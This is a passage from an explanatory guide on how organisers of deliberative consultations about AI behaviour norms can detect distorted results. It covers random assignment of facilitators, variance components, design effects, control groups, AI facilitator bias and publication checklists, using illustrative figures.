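| Procedural script for facilitators | Facilitator effects | Indirect | No detectable differences between scripted facilitators | Less room to help a stuck group |
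| AI-generated missing viewpoints | One-sided arguments | Indirect | Students found them useful | Caricature, and an excuse not to invite real people |
| Facilitator training | Domination and facilitator effects | Customary | Unknown | Pay, and shared habits |
| Neutrality pledge | Facilitator effects | Customary | Unknown | False reassurance |

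## How can an organiser tell whether a result was distorted?

Participants' answers shouldn't depend on which group they joined or who facilitated it. An organiser who assigns people and facilitators at random can check this by comparing closing questionnaire answers across groups and facilitators. The check can't reveal a bias that affected every group equally, such as a slanted briefing or the leaning of an AI facilitator used in all of them. To find such a bias, the organiser has to run some groups differently and compare the results.

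These methods come mainly from trials in medicine and education. The published reports on AI consultations don't include this kind of analysis, so the worked examples below use illustrative figures.

### Decisions to make before the first session

Suppose the medical-advice consultation ends with 62% of participants in favour of refusing questions about dosage. Whether anyone can check that figure for distortion depends on choices the developer made beforehand.

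The developer has to assign people to groups at random, so that the groups' considered views differ only by chance. It also has to assign facilitators at random. If the most experienced facilitators get the groups that look difficult, nobody can later separate the facilitator's influence from the group's character. Random assignment is practical, since the organisers of a Deliberative Poll that J-PAL summarises used it for both participants and facilitators. Each facilitator should run at least two groups, because with only one, the facilitator's effect can't be separated from the group's.

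Several groups have to discuss the same question, because one group's answer may be a poor guide to another's. In *3D-printed models in the courtroom*, two of four mock juries returned a guilty verdict and two a not guilty verdict, although 10 of the 13 jurors said they believed the defendant was guilty. Some thought the evidence fell short of what a conviction requires. Because a group's verdict can differ from its members' beliefs, the developer also needs each person's private answers from before and after the discussion. It can use them to calculate homogenization, polarization and domination for every group.

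A developer could check whether a group would reach the same answer twice. Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021) tested this in *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?* by changing jurors' pseudonyms so that they wouldn't realise they had met before. According to JD Supra's *Trust the norming effect*, the experiment had 1,403 participants and 259 trials, and the juries were generally consistent. This suggests that their decisions weren't just chance, but it doesn't rule out distortion, because a group that defers to the same respected member both times would also be consistent.

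### Splitting up the variation

A participant's answer after the discussion can be written as a sum:

answer = overall average + facilitator's effect + group's effect + individual difference

If the last three parts are unrelated to one another, their variances add up to the total variance. In the following invented example, 12 people give ratings from 0 (always answer) to 10 (always refuse).

| Facilitator | Group | Answers | Group's average | Facilitator's average |
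|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 6, 7, 8 | 7 | 6 |
| A | 2 | 4, 5, 6 | 5 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 5 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 4 |

The overall average is 5, and the squared distances of the 12 answers from it add up to 32. Of that total, 12 comes from the distance between each facilitator's average and the overall average, 12 from the distance between each group's average and its facilitator's average, and 8 from differences within groups.

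These raw shares exaggerate the first two parts, because small groups differ by chance even if nobody influences anyone. To correct for this, the analyst divides each part by its degrees of freedom, which are 1 for the facilitators, 2 for the groups and 8 for the individuals. This gives 12, 6 and 1. The variance components are then:

- individuals: 1
- groups: (6 − 1) / 3 people per group = 1.67
- facilitators: (12 − 6) / 6 people per facilitator = 1

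Facilitators account for 27% of the total of 3.67, groups for 45% and individuals for 27%. Such an estimate would be nearly useless with only two facilitators. Real groups usually differ much less than these.

The intraclass correlation is the share of variance that members of the same group have in common. It is also the correlation between the answers of two people from the same group. Here it equals (1 + 1.67) / 3.67, or 0.73.

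Because participants are randomly assigned to groups, this correlation should be close to zero before the discussion. If it isn't, something went wrong with the assignment. *Inference for Group Interaction Experiments* (Fu, Samii and Wang, 2026) shows that any correlation beyond chance after the discussion is due to what happened in the groups. By the paper's formula, a consultation with 24 groups of ten would need a correlation of about 0.05 to reach statistical significance.

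They also reanalysed an experiment in which groups of five discussed how to redistribute income. Among women in mixed groups, the correlation was between 0.18 and 0.39 for how long they talked and how often they raised issues such as caring for children. Both are measures of speech, which depends directly on the conversation, so correlations between private opinions could be much lower.

A correlation doesn't prove that discussion made people's opinions worse. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017), people's numerical estimates became more alike within groups and less alike between them, yet the combined revised estimates from a few different groups were very accurate. One group in the medical-advice consultation may differ from the others because its pharmacy assistant spoke up. The developer can learn from the analysis that some groups ended up away from their considered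 view, but needs the transcripts to find out which ones and why.

### How many independent views?

Members of a group who have influenced one another provide less information than the same number of strangers. If *N* people answer independently, the variance of their average is σ²/*N*, where σ² is the variance of individual answers. In groups of *n*, each person also shares a correlation of *ρ* with *n* − 1 others, and each of these pairs adds to the variance:

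variance of the average = (σ²/*N*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

*Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* (Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge, 2015) calls the part in square brackets the design effect. Dividing the number of people by the design effect gives the effective sample, the number of independent people who would give an equally precise average. With 500 people in 50 groups of ten and a correlation of 0.10, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.10 = 1.9 and the effective sample is 263.

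Facilitators who run several groups reduce it further. Suppose each runs *k* groups, and people in different groups with the same facilitator have a correlation of *ρ*ꜰ. Each person then has *n*(*k* − 1) such people, so the design effect becomes:

1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ* + *n*(*k* − 1)*ρ*ꜰ

If each facilitator runs five groups and *ρ*ꜰ is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 0.9 + 2.0 = 3.9, and the effective sample size falls to 128.

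| 500 people in 50 groups | Design effect | Effective sample | Margin of error for a result near 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correlation | 1.0 | 500 | ±4.4 points |
| 50 facilitators, one group each | 1.9 | 263 | ±6.0 points |
| 25 facilitators, two groups each | 2.4 | 208 | ±6.8 points |
| 10 facilitators, five groups each | 3.9 | 128 | ±8.7 points |

Both correlations are illustrative. On a yes-or-no question with opinion evenly split, a value of 0.05 means that facilitators typically move support up or down by about 11 percentage points. That would be a lot for facilitators who keep their views to themselves, so the true correlation may well be lower. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives a range of 0.00 to 0.20 for most intraclass correlations in practice.

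Researchers in other fields already plan for facilitator effects. The *Study protocol for ‘The Project About Loneliness and Social networks (PALS)’* assumed a correlation of 0.05 among the 12 people assigned to each facilitator, which raised the required sample from 216 to 335 participants before allowing for dropouts.

An organiser with money for another 500 people should put them in new groups rather than add them to existing ones. With a within-group correlation of 0.10, and ignoring facilitator effects, 100 groups of ten have an effective sample of 526, compared with 345 for 50 groups of twenty. A larger effective sample makes the result more precise but doesn't correct the bias from a slanted briefing.

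### What would have happened without the event?

People's opinions can become more alike even if they never meet. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) compared participants in Meta's 2022 and 2023 forums with control groups that only answered the two questionnaires. In 2022, the variance of the control group's answers rose on only 2 of 71 questions, and the median change was a fall of 6.8%, compared with a fall of 4.0% among participants. Without the control group, Meta could have concluded that deliberation made opinions converge, when participants had converged less than the control group. In 2023, participants converged more, with a median fall of 9.3% compared with 5.8% in the control group.

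A second control group that reads the booklet and watches the experts, but doesn't discuss anything, would help separate the effect of the briefing from the effect of the discussion.

Goyal and colleagues also measured whether participants changed places when ranked from least to most supportive. They reason that conformity would pull everyone towards the average but keep them in the same order, whereas real reconsideration would turn some sceptics into supporters and some supporters into sceptics. Participants changed places more than controls did on 97% of the questions in 2022 and 93% in 2023.

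This is weaker evidence against conformity than it looks, because the researchers ranked the whole sample rather than each group separately. Suppose the carer starts at 3 and gives in to a group that settles on 7, while someone else starts at 5 and gives in to a group that settles on 4. The two have swapped places in the ranking, although neither reconsidered anything. An organiser who uses this measure should also calculate it within groups.

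### Biases that every group shares

As in the São Tomé forum, an organiser can't detect a leaning that every facilitator shares, or a slant in the booklet or the remit, by comparing groups.

Using one AI facilitator everywhere can make a distorted result look more reliable. In the example with ten facilitators, 5% of the variance came from differences between them. If a single model replaces them all, that 5% disappears from the data, even if the model leans as far as a typical human did. An analyst would then calculate an effective sample of 339, which is larger than for any of the arrangements with human facilitators in the table. But the developer has tried only one facilitator, so the 500 answers would be worth about 19 independent ones as evidence of what people would say under facilitators in general.

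Using a model removes differences between facilitators, which Parisi and colleagues count as an advantage. This does help in comparing facilitation strategies, but they noticed the apparent shift in donations only because some of their discussions had no facilitator. The shifts tended to be larger for charities where people's allocations varied more, so an organiser should compare results for each norm and pay most attention to the contested norms.

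A comparison arm is a set of groups that the organiser runs differently to check for distortion. It could use another company's model, another briefing or no facilitator. Comparing two models won't reveal a leaning they share. Groups without a facilitator avoid that problem, but they also lose the help with speaking turns, so a difference in their results isn't necessarily due to bias. Spada and Vreeland describe their method of random assignment as relatively inexpensive, and suggest using it to test information packages and framing as well. An organiser can test the model and the briefing at the same time by giving each version of the briefing to half the groups under each model. Both comparisons then use all the groups.

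Most consultations are too small to detect a modest bias this way. With 500 people split between two models and a correlation of 0.10 within groups, the difference in support for a norm has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. With the 240 people in the medical-advice consultation, it is about 17. Adjusting for people's first answers would narrow these margins, and a company that uses the same facilitator repeatedly could combine results from several consultations. The company should also name the most important norms in advance, because among 40 norms, about two would show a significant difference by chance.

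### Checks on the wording

A developer can measure opinions accurately and still misrepresent them in the written norms. One check is parallel synthesis, in which two teams independently write norms from the same records. If one team writes "refuse questions about dosage" and the other writes "give the leaflet dose but never change a prescribed one", the developer knows that the difference came from the analysts.

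There seems to be no published trial of this in a consultation on AI, but there is indirect evidence that analysts would disagree. Goyal and colleagues asked four graduate students to label 40 remarks from the Shaping Our Future discussions as supporting, opposing or neutral towards a proposal, and all four agreed on only 15. If readers disagree this often about single remarks, they are likely to disagree about what 24 groups wanted.

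Language models could act as additional teams, but at least one team should be human, because agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement between people. The model-written summaries that Zhu and colleagues tested tended to under-represent minority views, so several models could leave out the carer's distinction in the same way.

Participants can catch mistakes that every team makes if the developer sends them the draft norms and asks privately whether the wording matches what they meant. Most people will approve of a vague norm, so it helps to ask about specific cases too. If 70% of participants say that the assistant should read out the dose on a leaflet, a clause that forbids this doesn't represent them, even if they approved the clause.

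A minority report, written by the people who disagree, records their reasons as well as how many of them there are. It also shows the developer whether they reject the whole norm or want one exception. None of the studies here measured how much either safeguard improves the final text.

An organiser can use transcripts to compare what people said with how their opinions moved. Goyal and colleagues used language models to rate 6,232 remarks from Shaping Our Future. When the average remark in a group was one point more supportive of a proposal, on a scale from 0 to 2, the group's private opinion moved 1.6 points further towards it, on a scale from 0 to 10. Members who said nothing on the topic also moved, by 1.2 points. The link was stronger where speakers supported their views with examples or anecdotes, but not where they raised new ideas. The briefing may have persuaded people before they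 spoke, so this doesn't show that the remarks caused the shifts. An organiser can still use this kind of analysis to find groups that moved a long way with little reasoning, and read those transcripts first.

### What evaluation frameworks leave out

*Assessing the effectiveness of climate assemblies* (2025) reviews 12 approaches to evaluating citizens' assemblies, including OECD guidelines, and identifies 94 criteria among them. These include recruitment, the choice of evidence, the quality of discussion and the effect on policy. The review finds that evaluations concentrate on procedure and participants' satisfaction, and rarely track whether recommendations lead to policy changes. It proposes a framework for tracking this, which the researchers piloted at two European assemblies.

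Similar tools exist for citizens' juries, smaller assemblies of about 25 to 35 people. *Towards Evidence of Rigour in Empirical Deliberative Democratic Methods* adapts the OECD's criteria to them. In *Developing and applying a deductive coding framework*, Scott, Sims and colleagues (2019) offer a way to assess what jurors say against the goals of a jury. In *Assessing the Quality of Community Jury Deliberations*, Abukmail, Dennison and colleagues applied a coding framework to online and in-person juries. They judged the discussions in both to be of high quality but warned about dominant personalities in the in-person juries.

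*Deliberating the algorithmic future* asks whether the process of a jury on AI takes non-experts' knowledge seriously, and whether the jury's results could change how AI develops rather than reaffirm the technology under discussion. The second question helps an organiser check the remit, which comparing groups with the same remit cannot do.

These frameworks mostly use evidence from the event itself, such as questionnaires, interviews, observation and transcripts. A jury could score well on all of them and still reach a conclusion that a second jury, with a different facilitator, would have rejected. Even a single assembly can check for facilitator influence if it assigns facilitators to tables at random and collects private answers before members first change tables, because the tables are no longer independent after that.

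### What to publish

Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu (2007) posted the data and analysis code for *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations*, their study in São Tomé and Príncipe, along with notes on how to interpret the share of variation due to leaders. Such openness is valuable, as Imai and Yamamoto showed when they reanalysed the experiment and separated a fairly solid finding from a doubtful one.

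Transcripts about health can identify people even without names, so some of the material below may have to go only to researchers who agree to protect it. A consultation on AI norms should publish:

- the remit, the briefing, the experts' names and the facilitators' instructions, including the exact model and prompts if the facilitator was an AI
- how many people the organisers invited, how many came, and how they assigned people and facilitators to groups
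- each person's answers before and after, with codes for the group and the facilitator, and the control group's answers to both questionnaires
- the intraclass correlation and effective sample for each main question, and the results of every comparison arm
- the transcripts, and a record of how the analysts merged, reworded or dropped each proposal
- votes on every norm, including those that failed, with minority reports
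- the final text of the behaviour specification, and the developer's reasons for each norm it changed or rejected
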